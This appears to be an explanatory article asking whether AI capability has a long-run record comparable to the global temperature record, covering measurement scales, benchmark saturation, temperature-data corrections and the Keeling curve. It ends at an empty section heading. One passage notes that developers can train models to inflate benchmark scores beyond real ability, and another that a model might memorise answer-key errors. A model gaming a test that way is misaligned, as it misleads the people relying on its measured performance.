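# Does AI Capability Have an Equivalent of the Global Temperature Record?

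## What must a measure do to serve as a long-run record?

A long-run record is a series of measurements that people can compare across decades because its unit keeps its meaning. The global temperature record, for example, goes back to the 1850s. Once climate scientists have corrected for changes in how and where observers took readings, 14 °C in 1900 means the same warmth as 14 °C in 2026. Tests of artificial intelligence stay useful for a much shorter time. A language test from 2019 cannot be used to measure how capable a leading model of 2026 is, or whether it is better than a leading model of 2025, because both answer almost every question correctly.

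### The vocabulary of AI testing

Most of the AI systems at issue are large language models, which produce text and computer code by predicting one small piece at a time. Developers build them in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. In post-training, which is mainly reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to good results. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that post-training teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. A measure of capability can capture the effects of one stage and miss those of the other.

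A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score models, usually from 0% to 100%. One of the most cited early benchmarks, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), appeared in 2020. It covers subjects from history and genetics to international law, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. A benchmark is saturated when frontier models, the most capable at a given date, score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. The research group Epoch AI finds that this tends to happen within one to three years. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that researchers had no meaningful way to compare GPT-2, from 2019, with Claude 3.7, from 2025, because benchmarks were saturating ever faster and had no common unit.

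### What a record is for

AI capability has no equivalent of what climate scientists call a climate data record. A committee of the US National Research Council, quoted in the Climate Data Guide's *Climate Data Records*, defined one as a series of measurements long, consistent and continuous enough to determine how the climate varies and changes.

The most basic use of such a record is to detect change. Dee, Thorne and colleagues (2021), in *The Critical Role of Observations in Informing Climate Science, Assessment and Policy*, explain that daily, seasonal and multi-year swings hide slow trends, and that only a long series of consistent quality reveals them. AI capability also fluctuates, because companies release models in bursts and a single release may be unusually strong in one subject.

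A record also lets people check forecasts. Dee and colleagues note that nobody can verify projections of how extremes will change in a region without historical observations. A forecast of AI capability in 2036 would be similarly hard to check if it predicted a score on a benchmark that will be too easy for every model by 2029.

If a measure is used to set limits, its unit must keep the same meaning for as long as the limits apply. The Paris Agreement commits governments to hold warming well below 2 °C and to try for 1.5 °C, and observations are the only way to monitor whether they succeed. In November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed how well a model predicts text as a shared metric for comparing AI developers and informing common safety standards. As Kaplan summarises the idea, each company would adopt common limits and would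 not cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

### Ranks, degrees and kelvins

All of these uses involve the size of a change as well as its direction, and not every set of numbers carries information about size. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by which changes to the numbers preserve the information they record. Three of its types matter here.

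An ordinal scale records only order. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 9 to 10, and any other increasing set of numbers would preserve the ranking. On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal amounts. Celsius is the standard example. Its zero is a convention, and converting it to Fahrenheit, by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, keeps equal steps equal. A ratio scale, such as Kelvin, also has a true zero, and "twice as much" makes sense only on a scale of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example that an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. Those temperatures are about 333 K and 303 K, a difference of about 10%.

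Claims about the speed of progress need at least an interval scale. Suppose the best models of four successive years score 1, 2, 3 and 4, which looks like steady progress. Squaring the scores gives 1, 4, 9 and 16, which looks like acceleration, while taking their square roots makes progress appear to slow. The order of the models is the same in all three versions. If the scale records only order, the three versions are equally valid, and the question of whether progress sped up has no answer.

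An interval scale permits only changes of the form x′ = ax + b, with a positive. The b cancels out of every difference, and the a multiplies every difference equally, so the ratio of one year's gain to the previous year's, (x₃ − x₂)/(x₂ − x₁), is the same whatever unit and zero point are chosen. An interval scale can therefore support the claim that progress doubled in speed, but saying that one model is twice as capable as another, or giving a growth rate in per cent a year, requires a true zero.

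Researchers regularly make claims of this sort. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the top score on its AI capability index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. This comparison makes sense only if a point represents the same amount of capability at the bottom of the index as at the top.

A raw benchmark score does not meet that condition. A model that scores 40% has correctly answered twice as many questions as one that scores 20%, but the score can only rank the two models by capability, because the gap between them depends on which questions the benchmark's makers happened to include. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces a later table in which Stevens lists raw scores, along with the hardness of minerals, among the ordinal scales.

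Statisticians have never fully accepted this classification. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that its users ignore both the early criticisms and decades of later work in data analysis, and *On Measurement Scales* argues that the divide between ordinal and interval is too coarse to guide practice. Stevens himself accepted that psychologists often got fruitful results by averaging ordinal data, with an error that grows as the steps become more unequal. It seems right to treat the distinction as a matter of degree for AI too. A measure can be close to an interval scale over part of its range and badly distorted elsewhere, and how much the distortion matters depends on its size relative to the change someone claims to see.

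### From scores to capability: the logistic curve

One way to get from scores to something with more even steps is to assume a curve that links the two. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* gives each model a single number for its capability, much like a chess player's rating, and each benchmark a number for its difficulty. The capability number is latent, meaning that nobody observes it and researchers infer it from scores. Because a score cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, the curve joining capability to score has to flatten at both ends, like a stretched S. The usual choice for this curve, the link function, is the logistic:

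score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α the discrimination, or how steeply scores climb as capability rises. With α set to 1, the curve gives these values:

| Capability minus difficulty | Expected score |
|---|---|
| −4 | 2% |
| −2 | 12% |
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| +1 | 73% |
| +2 | 88% |
| +3 | 95% |
| +4 | 98% |

A score of 50% means that the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A score of 88% puts the model two units above the benchmark, and 12% puts it two units below. These are the curve's units, which the published index rescales. Equal gains in capability produce very unequal gains in score. The first unit above the midpoint adds 23 percentage points, while the fourth adds only 3.

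The same arithmetic explains saturation. On a test of 100 questions, random variation in the difference between two models' scores is roughly 7 points in the middle of the range and 2.5 points near the top. A one-unit lead that starts from 50% is more than three times as large as the random variation, while a lead of the same size between 95% and 98% is hard to distinguish from chance.

Epoch AI's data include many models in this position. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates a hard American high-school competition. The first test was nearly too easy to measure the model's ability, and the second was far too hard. By August 2025, GPT-5 at its high setting had reached 91% on OTIS Mock AIME, so researchers had to turn to FrontierMath, a much harder collection of problems, where it scored 27%.

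The curve is S-shaped because scores are bounded, but the exact form of the S is a choice. A different link function would fit many of the same scores and space the models differently, so the steps on the scale are even only to the extent that the chosen form is right.

### Six tests for a candidate

How much a measure must do depends on its use. A ranking is enough to show whether this year's best model beats last year's. A limit meant to hold for twenty years needs a measure that does far more. Climate monitoring practice and the ways benchmarks fail suggest six tests for such a measure.

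1. The unit keeps its meaning. The Global Climate Observing System, or GCOS, sets international requirements for climate data. GCOS's *About Essential Climate Variables* lists ten monitoring principles, among them that calibration should trace back to SI units or to reference observations, and that observers should document sites, instruments and procedures as carefully as the data. Conditions matter at least as much in AI. In Epoch AI's results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 22% on OTIS Mock AIME when it answered without extended reasoning, and 58% with the largest allowance of reasoning. The model and the questions were the same both times.

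2. The measure has no ceiling in the range that matters. Every instrument gives out somewhere. Mercury freezes at about −39 °C, and observers in colder places used alcohol thermometers instead. A ceiling does harm only when the thing being measured gets there, and frontier models reach 100%, or near enough, on one benchmark after another. A floor does the same harm at the other end, since a score of 0% cannot separate a model that just misses the easiest question from one that produces gibberish.

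3. Old and new instruments overlap. The US National Academies advise running an old observing system alongside its replacement for long enough to cover the full range of the variable, so that scientists can work out a conversion between the two. The full range is the hard part for AI. Only five model versions in Epoch AI's list have scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, and every one of them got 82% or more on the first and 7% or less on the second. That is like calibrating two thermometers against each other on days when one is close to its top mark and the other close to its bottom. Benchmarks of middling difficulty can bridge such a gap, provided that someone ran enough models on them.

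4. Independent series agree. If separate groups with separate instruments find the same trend, a fault in any one of them becomes an unlikely explanation. AI has a candidate for this kind of agreement: Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024 and points to a 40% acceleration in METR's measurements of task length in October of the same year. How much that is worth depends on whether the two series could share an error. Two groups that both switched to harder reasoning problems at about the same time might see the same bend for the same bad reason.

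5. The thing measured does not react to being measured. Reading a thermometer does not change the weather. People do respond to the temperature record, by cutting emissions for instance, but the response reaches the reading only by way of the actual climate. An AI developer has a shortcut. It can train a model on problems that resemble a benchmark's and raise the score by more than it raises the ability the benchmark was meant to capture. Benchmark makers react as well, since they pick problems that current models find hard. Attaching a limit to a measure makes the shortcut more tempting, so this test bears hardest on proposals like Pachocki's.

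6. The number has a known link to what people care about. Governments could write the Paris goals in degrees because researchers had tied degrees of warming to heatwaves, sea level and harvests. The corresponding questions about AI are whether it can do a given job, speed up research or break into a computer network, and a benchmark score answers them loosely at best. Understanding AI expects the gap to widen as models take on tasks that last weeks or months, partly because managers already struggle to judge human work of that length. A measure can have a perfectly steady unit and still fail here. Words produced per second is one: a company can double it by running the same model on more chips, and the model will be no better at anything except finishing sooner.

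## How has the temperature record kept its meaning since the 1850s?

Scientists calculate global mean surface temperature by averaging air temperatures from a metre or two above the ground on land with water temperatures from near the surface of the sea. One of the longest versions is HadCRUT5, which the UK's Met Office and the University of East Anglia compile for every month since January 1850. Measurement has changed greatly since then. Weather stations opened, moved and closed, ships' crews stopped using buckets to sample seawater, and Antarctica had no lasting network of stations until the 1950s. Climate scientists have had to work out how each change affected the readings and correct for it.

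### From thermometers to a global average

Morice, Kennedy and colleagues (2021), in *An Updated Assessment of Near-Surface Temperature Change From 1850*, set out the calculation behind HadCRUT5. They divide the globe into boxes of 5° of latitude by 5° of longitude. From each station's average for a month they subtract the station's own average for that month over the years 1961–1990. The result is an anomaly, a temperature expressed as the difference from the same place's average over a reference period. They average the anomalies of all the stations in a box, do the same with readings from ships and buoys, and combine the two:

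box anomaly = f × land anomaly + (1 − f) × sea anomaly

Here f is the share of the box that is land. In any box with a weather station, f is kept at 25% or more, because a small island's readings would otherwise have almost no effect on the box's value. For example, if an island covers 3% of its box, with a land anomaly of 1.2 °C and a sea anomaly of 0.8 °C, the box's anomaly is 0.25 × 1.2 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.9 °C. The last step is to average the boxes, weighted by area, because they narrow towards the poles, and a box at 60° north covers about half the area of one on the equator.

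The balance between land and sea matters because land warms faster. According to the Met Office's *Global climate data set update reveals greater warming*, land had warmed by 1.6 °C since the late nineteenth century, compared with about 1.1 °C for the globe as a whole.

Mixing air and water temperatures is a compromise. Using air temperature everywhere would be more natural, but daytime air readings at sea have large errors, and fewer ships now take them. Automatic buoys, by contrast, measure water temperature cheaply and often. In climate models, the air over the sea warms slightly faster than the water, so anyone comparing a model with the record has to blend the model's temperatures the same way. The blend still works as a long-run measure because its makers apply the same definition to every year.

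### Why the record uses anomalies

If a valley station averages 15 °C and a mountain station averages 5 °C, their mean is 10 °C. If the mountain station closes, the mean jumps to 15 °C, although no place has become warmer. But if both stations are 0.3 °C warmer than their own 1961–1990 averages, the mean anomaly is 0.3 °C both before and after the closure.

This works only if the two places warm and cool together. If the mountain were 0.5 °C above its average and the valley 0.3 °C, the closure would move the mean anomaly from 0.4 °C to 0.3 °C, an error one-fiftieth the size of the original. Neighbouring places mostly do warm and cool together. A cold month in Paris is usually a cold month in Brussels, whereas the actual temperatures of a mountain and a valley a few kilometres apart may differ by 10 °C all year round. Morice and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the anomalies and found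 that their similarity fades with distance on a scale of about 1,300 km. A sparse network can therefore track changes in temperature much better than it can measure the temperature itself. Skeptical Science, a website that reprinted the World Meteorological Organization's figures for 2025, gives the actual global average as 15.08 °C, with an uncertainty of around 0.5 °C, about four times that of the year's anomaly.

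Climate policy measures warming from "pre-industrial" times, which in practice means the average of 1850–1900. To convert HadCRUT5 to this baseline, one subtracts the average anomaly of those 51 years from every value, which leaves the differences between years unchanged. Morice and colleagues point out that the choice of period is a compromise, because natural swings and outside influences on the climate affected those years too. Those years also have the fewest readings in the record, and an error in their average shifts every later figure for "warming since pre-industrial times" by the same amount.

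### Moved stations

Anomalies solve the problem of stations that close, but when a station moves, its new readings are no longer comparable with its old average. Air cools by roughly 6.5 °C for every kilometre of height, so moving a thermometer 100 metres uphill lowers its readings by about 0.65 °C. That would hide about three decades of warming at the average rate since the 1970s, roughly 0.2 °C a decade.

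Climate scientists find such breaks by subtracting the readings of neighbouring stations from those of the suspect one. Weather that affected the whole region cancels out, and a station move appears as a step on a particular date. They then shift the readings before or after that date by the size of the step. National weather services make many of these corrections for HadCRUT5, while the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and the research group Berkeley Earth run algorithms that search all their stations for breaks. Urban growth is harder to correct for because it warms a station gradually. HadCRUT5 uses a wider uncertainty range to allow for any urban warming that remains.

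One station's correction can be large, but some stations move uphill and others downhill, so much of the error cancels over thousands of them. Sippel, Kent and colleagues (2024), in *Early-twentieth-century cold bias in ocean surface temperature observations*, consider the land record more reliable than the ocean record at large scales because its corrections are smaller and less systematic. The choice of stations also matters little. The number of usable stations grew from 4,842 in HadCRUT4 to 7,983 in HadCRUT5, and the added stations hardly affected the estimated global temperature changes since 1850.

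### Buckets, engine rooms and buoys

Errors in sea temperatures cancel out much less, because whole fleets changed their methods together. Before the Second World War, most crews hauled up a bucket of water and put a thermometer in it. The water cooled by evaporation while it stood on deck, and it cooled faster in the canvas buckets that replaced better-insulated wooden ones from around the late nineteenth century. Met Office scientists estimate this cooling with a physical model of how a bucket loses heat. Sippel and colleagues find that the standard correction raises the estimated global temperature of 1900–1940 by about 0.34 °C.

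Later ships measured the water they drew in to cool their engines. The engine room warmed this water before it reached the thermometer, so the readings were too high. This error shrank in the 1970s and again from the early 2000s, which hid part of the real warming because the earlier readings were too high and the latest were nearly right. HadCRUT4 had underestimated this effect, and the correction in HadCRUT5 raises the estimate of the sea's long-term warming.

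Drifting buoys now supply much of the data. They measure the water directly, at a depth of about 20 cm, and since the early 1990s enough of them have drifted near shipping routes for scientists to correct ship readings against them. For the decades between the war and the buoys, scientists use oceanographers' measurements to make the corrections. The sea record is therefore on a common scale, so the value for 1900 is roughly what a drifting buoy would have measured then. These comparisons provide the kind of overlap between instruments that the National Academies ask for, although for the oldest readings scientists have to use a model of a bucket in place of a second instrument.

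The record is still weakest during the Second World War. Scientists know little about how ships' crews took their readings in those years, so the global average for the 1940s is about as uncertain as the average for the years before the 1870s, when there were few readings.

The largest corrections to the record are to sea temperatures, and together they reduce the warming it shows. People who distrust the record sometimes suspect that the corrections create the warming. Raising the cold bucket readings of the early decades reduces the rise from then to now, and this outweighs the engine-room correction. Morice and colleagues state that the adjustments in all the main datasets leave less warming than the raw measurements show. The datasets differ from each other by less than the size of the adjustments.

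### Gaps near the poles

HadCRUT4 left a grid box empty when there were no readings from it. Averaging only the filled boxes amounts to assuming that the empty ones warm at the same rate as the rest, but the Arctic warms much faster. Suppose that 4% of the globe, roughly the area north of the Arctic Circle, is 3 °C above its average and has no thermometers, while the rest is 1 °C above. The true average is 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 3 = 1.08 °C, but the average of the filled boxes is 1.00 °C.

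HadCRUT5 comes in two versions, one with the gaps and one in which Morice and colleagues estimate the missing boxes from their neighbours. They give more weight to nearby and reliable readings, and leave a box empty if the nearest data are too far away to support a useful estimate. They also treat sea ice as land, because the air over ice behaves more like the air over frozen land than like the water underneath. Skeptical Science's *Major update to HadCRUT global temperature data set* reports that filling the gaps adds up to 0.1 °C to the estimated global temperature. It also reports that filling the gaps and applying the new sea corrections together raised the estimate of warming between 1850 and 2018 from 0.91 °C to 1.07 °C.

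The upward revision of 0.16 °C was about a sixth of the earlier figure, a large change for a record that governments use to judge their progress. But a degree meant the same thing before and after, and anyone could recompute every earlier year by the new method because the original readings still existed. Nobody can recompute earlier AI results this way if a company has retired the model or a laboratory has kept only the final scores.

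### How well the datasets agree

Several groups compile their own global temperature series. *State of the climate* (Hausfather, 2026) compares eight of them. The table shows the 2025 temperature in the five best-known series, in degrees Celsius above the 1850–1900 average.

| Dataset | First year | 2025 as published | 2025 on a common baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| HadCRUT5 | 1850 | 1.41 | 1.39 |
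| NOAA GlobalTemp | 1850 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| NASA GISTEMP | 1880 | 1.39 | 1.45 |
| Berkeley Earth | 1850 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Copernicus ERA5 | 1940 | 1.47 | 1.47 |

The eight datasets' published figures for 2025 range from 1.33 °C to 1.53 °C. When Hausfather gives every dataset the same pre-industrial baseline, the spread shrinks from 0.20 °C to 0.08 °C, so most of the disagreement about 2025 comes from different estimates of nineteenth-century temperatures. Readings from before 1900 are sparse, which makes the results depend more on how each group fills the gaps. Even with its gaps filled, HadCRUT5 did not cover 90% of the globe until the first decade of the twentieth century, and it passed 97% only in the 1960s, once Antarctica had permanent stations.

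The UN's World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) combined the eight datasets into a 2025 figure of 1.44 °C, give or take 0.13 °C. The datasets differ on whether 2025 was the second or third warmest year, but in all eight, the eleven warmest years are 2015–2025.

Differences of this size matter when a temperature is close to a limit. ERA5, which the European Copernicus programme produces by feeding past observations into a weather model, gave 2.05 °C for November 2026, the first month above 2 °C. As Hausfather (2026), in *The first month above 2C*, points out, the datasets have recently differed by as much as 0.1 °C, so others may well put the month below the line. The Paris goals refer to long-term warming in any case, which the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, defines as a 20-year average. By that measure the world is at 1.4 °C to 1.5 °C. (Whether the rise has accelerated is a separate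 and harder question.)

The eight datasets are not fully independent because they share sources. NOAA and NASA use the same collection of land stations and the same ocean dataset, and nearly every group takes its early ocean readings from a single international archive of ships' logs. An error in those logs would affect nearly all the datasets, and one probably did for about thirty years of the record.

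### A defect that lasted a century

Sippel and colleagues tested the land and sea halves of the record against each other. They used climate-model simulations, in which temperature is known everywhere, to train a statistical method to estimate the global temperature from only the places where real observers had taken readings. They did this separately for land stations and for ships, then applied the method to the actual observations. This gave them two estimates of global temperature since 1850, one from land data alone and one from sea data alone.

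The land and sea estimates agree closely on the overall warming from 1850–1900 to 2011–2020, with a rise of 1.06 °C in the land estimate and 1.10 °C in the sea estimate. They also agree on most of the ups and downs in between. Between about 1900 and 1930, however, the sea estimate is on average 0.26 °C colder, and the two do not diverge like this in any other period.

The cold could have been real, since the eruption of Krakatoa in 1883 cooled the oceans and the climate also varies by itself. But in the models, the effect of such eruptions on the sea surface fades too soon to explain three cold decades, and the gap between land and sea is well outside the range in 602 simulations of the period. That argument depends on the models, which might all be missing some process that can cool the oceans for decades without cooling the land.

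In 99 boxes along the world's coasts that have both land and sea readings, the sea appears to cool significantly more than the land beside it between the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Corals, whose chemistry records the temperature of the water they grew in, show cooling over the same decades in the western Atlantic but little change in the Indian Ocean or the western Pacific, while the ship readings show strong cooling in all three.

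The likely cause of the cold spell is a change in which countries' ships supplied the bucket measurements. The US Weather Bureau told its observers to keep the thermometer in the sample on deck for at least three minutes before reading it, which gave the water time to cool. Readings that probably come from American ships are more than 1 °C below the modern average, while British ones are about 0.5 °C below it. The mix of national fleets changed quickly in those years, and the standard corrections change too gradually to account for this. A correction based on coastal weather stations is about 0.70 °C, twice the standard one, and removes the cold spell.

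Night-time air temperatures from ships fit less well, because they also show a cold spell, though it ends around 1915. Some of those years were in fact cold, and Sippel and colleagues claim only that measurement errors explain most of the gap. Still, two of the people behind HadCRUT5 described the result as a sign that existing datasets had not corrected the ocean readings enough, in the accompanying *Nature* comment, *Revised historical record sharpens perspective on global warming* (Osborn and Kennedy, 2024).

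The defect does not change the estimate of warming since 1850–1900, because it begins after the baseline ends and stops long before the present. But it made the oceans seem to warm unusually fast from 1910 to 1940, and researchers spent years looking for natural causes of a rise that was partly an artefact of bucket measurements. A record can therefore be accurate over a century and still be wrong about a few decades within it. For AI, the whole series may be only a few years long, so an error lasting a fifth of the record would be much harder to see, and there may be no independent evidence, such as corals provide for ocean temperature, to check it against.

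### Does a global temperature exist?

All of this assumes that a global average temperature is meaningful, and *Does a Global Temperature Exist?* (Essex, McKitrick and Andresen, 2007) argues that it is not. It reasons that temperatures, unlike masses or energies, cannot be added to give a meaningful total. Two rooms at 20 °C do not make one room at 40 °C. The sum of a thousand temperatures is therefore not the amount of anything, and dividing it by a thousand does not give the temperature of anything.

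They add that there are endless ways to take an average, and there is no physical reason to prefer one. The choice can determine whether the result shows warming or cooling. Suppose a cold place goes from 250 K to 248 K while a warm one goes from 300 K to 302.2 K. The ordinary mean rises by 0.1 K, but the harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals and then takes the reciprocal of the result, falls by 0.3 K.

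The point about physics is correct, and the global average is best understood as an index. But the example works only if one place cools while the other warms. If every place warms, every average of this kind rises, and nearly every place on Earth has warmed. Over the length of the record, Morice and colleagues find one area of long-term cooling, south of Greenland and Iceland. The formula can still affect how large the warming looks. An average of the fourth powers of temperature, which govern how much heat a surface radiates, would also rise, but a degree of warming at 300 K would count about 1.7 times as much as a degree at 250 K, so the fast-warming Arctic would count for less.

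The objection does not apply to heat, which does add up. About nine-tenths of the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap goes into the oceans, whose heat content has grown by around 500 zettajoules (a zettajoule is a billion trillion joules) since the 1940s, and by about 23 in 2025 alone. Hausfather considers ocean heat content in many ways a much better measure of climate change than surface temperature, partly because it varies less from year to year. Surface temperature became the headline number because it has the longer record and is closer to what people and crops experience. An average over AI tests would need a similar defence. Most of the test scores would have to move in the same direction, and ideally some more physical quantity would move with them.

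### The Keeling curve

The Keeling curve, the other famous climate series, is much simpler. Since 1958 it has tracked the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. Its unit is parts per million (ppm), the number of carbon dioxide molecules in every million molecules of dry air. This is a ratio scale, so we can compare concentrations as percentages without first choosing a baseline. Today's concentration is about 50% higher than the 270–280 ppm that air bubbles in old ice show for the centuries before 1850.

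When the American scientist Charles David Keeling began studying carbon dioxide in the 1950s, its level seemed to vary so much from place to place that no reading could represent the globe. *Counting his years in CO2* (Viste, 2026) recounts that he went to a new weather observatory almost 3,400 metres up, far from cities and factories. The air there has mixed over thousands of miles of ocean before it arrives. A single well-placed station can therefore represent the global level of carbon dioxide, whereas measuring global temperature takes thousands of thermometers.

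The instrument shines infrared light through a sample of air, which absorbs more light the more carbon dioxide it contains. Such instruments drift, so operators regularly switch from outside air to cylinders of gas with a known carbon dioxide content and correct the readings for any error. Laboratories check the cylinders against a small set of primary standards. To measure these standards, chemists separate the carbon dioxide from a known amount of air and calculate its quantity from its pressure, volume and temperature. Every reading can therefore be traced through a chain of comparisons to basic physical units, so a new instrument can replace an old one without changing what a part per million means.

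NOAA's laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, maintains the standards that much of the world uses. In Mongabay's *Trump's budget would end 7 decades of climate data collection* (2025), a former head of the agency called the laboratory the "gold standard" for such work. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) describes calibration as an endless chore and says that keeping the readings of 1958 comparable with today's takes extreme care.

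Two groups independently measure carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa. The Scripps Institution of Oceanography, where Keeling worked, began in March 1958 and NOAA in May 1974, according to NOAA's *Trends in CO2*. Levels peak each May, before plants in the northern hemisphere absorb the gas over the summer. For May 2026, UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026) reports 432.00 ppm from Scripps and 432.3 ppm from NOAA, both up 1.8 ppm from the year before. The Scripps record began at about 315 ppm.

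Kalau (2026) notes in *Since 1958, instruments high on Mauna Loa have measured the carbon dioxide* that the Mauna Loa carbon dioxide record has gaps. The best-known recent one began in late November 2022, when the volcano erupted and lava cut the observatory's road and power line. Within weeks, NOAA and Scripps were both measuring on Maunakea, the next volcano to the north, and they resumed work on Mauna Loa in 2023. Symonds (2023), in *Carbon dioxide levels hit new records, find NOAA and Scripps*, reported a May 2023 peak of 424 ppm, in line with the steady climb of earlier years. The move did little harm to the record because the same reference gases tied both sites to the same scale and the air over the two remote summits is much alike.

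The Keeling curve tracks carbon dioxide, a cause of warming, while the temperature record tracks the warming itself. Neither can replace the other, because carbon dioxide is the largest of several drivers of temperature. Desdemona Despair's *Another record high for NOAA Annual Greenhouse Gas Index in 2025* (2026), a reprint of a NOAA release, reports that the combined heating effect of the long-lived greenhouse gases was 56% greater in 2025 than in 1990, with carbon dioxide responsible for 81% of the increase. NOAA can add the effects of different gases together because physics determines how much heat each one traps. Temperature also affects carbon dioxide to some degree. In its *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2027*, the Met Office expects the strong El Niño of 2026, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific, to push the rise in carbon dioxide towards record levels.

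Funding problems have threatened the Keeling Curve more often than lava has. In 1963, five years after the measurements began, federal cuts put them at risk. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed a budget that would close the Mauna Loa observatory, although by August Congress had left NOAA's funding largely intact, as Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2025) reported. In April 2026 a pause in federal grants forced NOAA's monitoring laboratory to send staff home until the money arrived on the 16th. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reported at the time that the administration's proposed budget would again end funding for Mauna Loa and the rest of the network.

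Scripps has some private support and might find other sponsors to keep its instruments on the mountain. It could also move them elsewhere in Hawaii, but that would put a break in the record, according to ABC17 News. The record's fame has not made it easier to fund, because agencies fund research by region and discipline and few of them see monitoring the whole planet as their job, according to the article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

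## Why do AI benchmarks wear out within a few years?

A thermometer made in 1900 would still be useful today, because the climate has warmed by little more than one degree and the thermometer's scale covers dozens. AI models go from the bottom to the top of a typical benchmark's scale in a few years. How long this takes depends on how widely its questions vary in difficulty and how fast models improve, though faulty questions and leaked answers can make it useless sooner.

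### The useful life of a test

Suppose a benchmark is useful while the best models score between 10% and 90%. Rearranging the logistic formula gives the capability at which a model reaches a score s:

C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α

At 90% the logarithm is 2.20, and at 10% it is −2.20. The difficulty D cancels out of the difference, so the useful band is 4.39/α wide whether the test is easy or hard. If the best models gain g points of capability a year, then

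useful life in years = 4.39 / (α × g)

We can roughly estimate α from the scores Epoch AI lists for GSM8K, the grade-school word problems. Llama 2-7B, with a capability of 98 on Epoch AI's scale, scored 17%, and GPT-4, at 126, scored 92%. A logistic curve through those two points has a discrimination α of about 0.15 per point of capability, which makes the band 29 points wide. A frontier that advances 14 points a year crosses the band in 2.1 years, and one that advances 6 points a year crosses it in 4.9 years.

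A test whose questions are all about equally hard has a steeper curve and a shorter life. The same sum for OTIS Mock AIME, the imitation of a high-school competition, gives a discrimination of about 0.25 and a band of only 18 points. The best score on Epoch AI's list was 7% in June 2024 and 91% in August 2025, fourteen months later. (Both estimates are rough, since each uses only two models.)

Adding questions extends a benchmark's useful life only modestly. With enough questions, researchers could tell models apart at scores from 5% to 95%, but this would widen the range of ability the benchmark can measure by only a third, extending its useful life from 2.1 years to 2.8.

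### What studies of many benchmarks found

Researchers noticed the pattern before chatbots were popular. Kiela and colleagues, who introduced a test-building platform called Dynabench in 2021, pointed out that computers had needed well over a decade to match people at reading handwritten digits, but only about a year on GLUE, a set of language tasks. In 2022 Ott and colleagues mapped 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision. Many had quickly neared saturation, and many others were never widely used.

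*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic recent study. The researchers collected benchmarks from 61 reports by large AI developers and from widely cited papers, then kept 60 text-based ones with clear scoring and current results. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the statistical uncertainty in that gap. Their saturation index is e^(−R²), where R is that ratio. The index is close to 1 when the top five models are indistinguishable and close to 0 when they are far apart.

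By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated. The share was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, although only four benchmarks had secret questions. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

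The count of 29 depends heavily on one convention. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root when they calculate uncertainty, so a test with 500 questions counts as one with 22. If the top model scores 90% on that test and the fifth-ranked model scores 86%, the index is 0.84, which they class as high. With all 500 questions counted, it is 0.02, which they class as low. In their own check, switching between the two methods barely changes the ranking of benchmarks, but only 18% of benchmarks stay in the same class. Their finding that larger tests saturate less also follows partly from their formula, which gives larger tests a smaller uncertainty.

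The index can also be high when the top models all score close to 20%, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation and expect better models to break. Finding out how long a test stayed useful requires following it over time, because a snapshot of 60 tests of different ages cannot show this. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Epoch AI records a rise from 31% for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 87% for Grok 4 in July 2025.

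### MMLU and its wrong answers

MMLU was useful for about two and a half years. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that GPT-3 led with 43.9% when the test came out in 2020, while the older GPT-2 got 32.4%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023. GPT-4o scored 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. Companies largely stopped reporting MMLU scores after that.

The scores stopped short of 100% because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. If the answer key lists B when the right answer is C, a model that answers C is marked wrong. The practical ceiling is therefore near 93%, and a model that scored much higher would probably have memorised the errors. The floor is 25%, the score from guessing among four options. The middle four-fifths of this range runs from about 32% to 86%, almost exactly the scores of GPT-2 and GPT-4.

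Near such a ceiling, progress looks smaller than it is. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.1, the score rose by less than 4 points, but the gap to the ceiling fell by about half, from 7 points to 3. According to Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, faulty questions can also promote weaker models and penalise better ones, for instance when a formatting error causes the grader to reject a correct answer.

MMLU's lead author, Dan Hendrycks, helped write a harder successor, Humanity's Last Exam, which appeared in early 2025. The best score rose from 13.4% at its release to 44.7% by April 2026.

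### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

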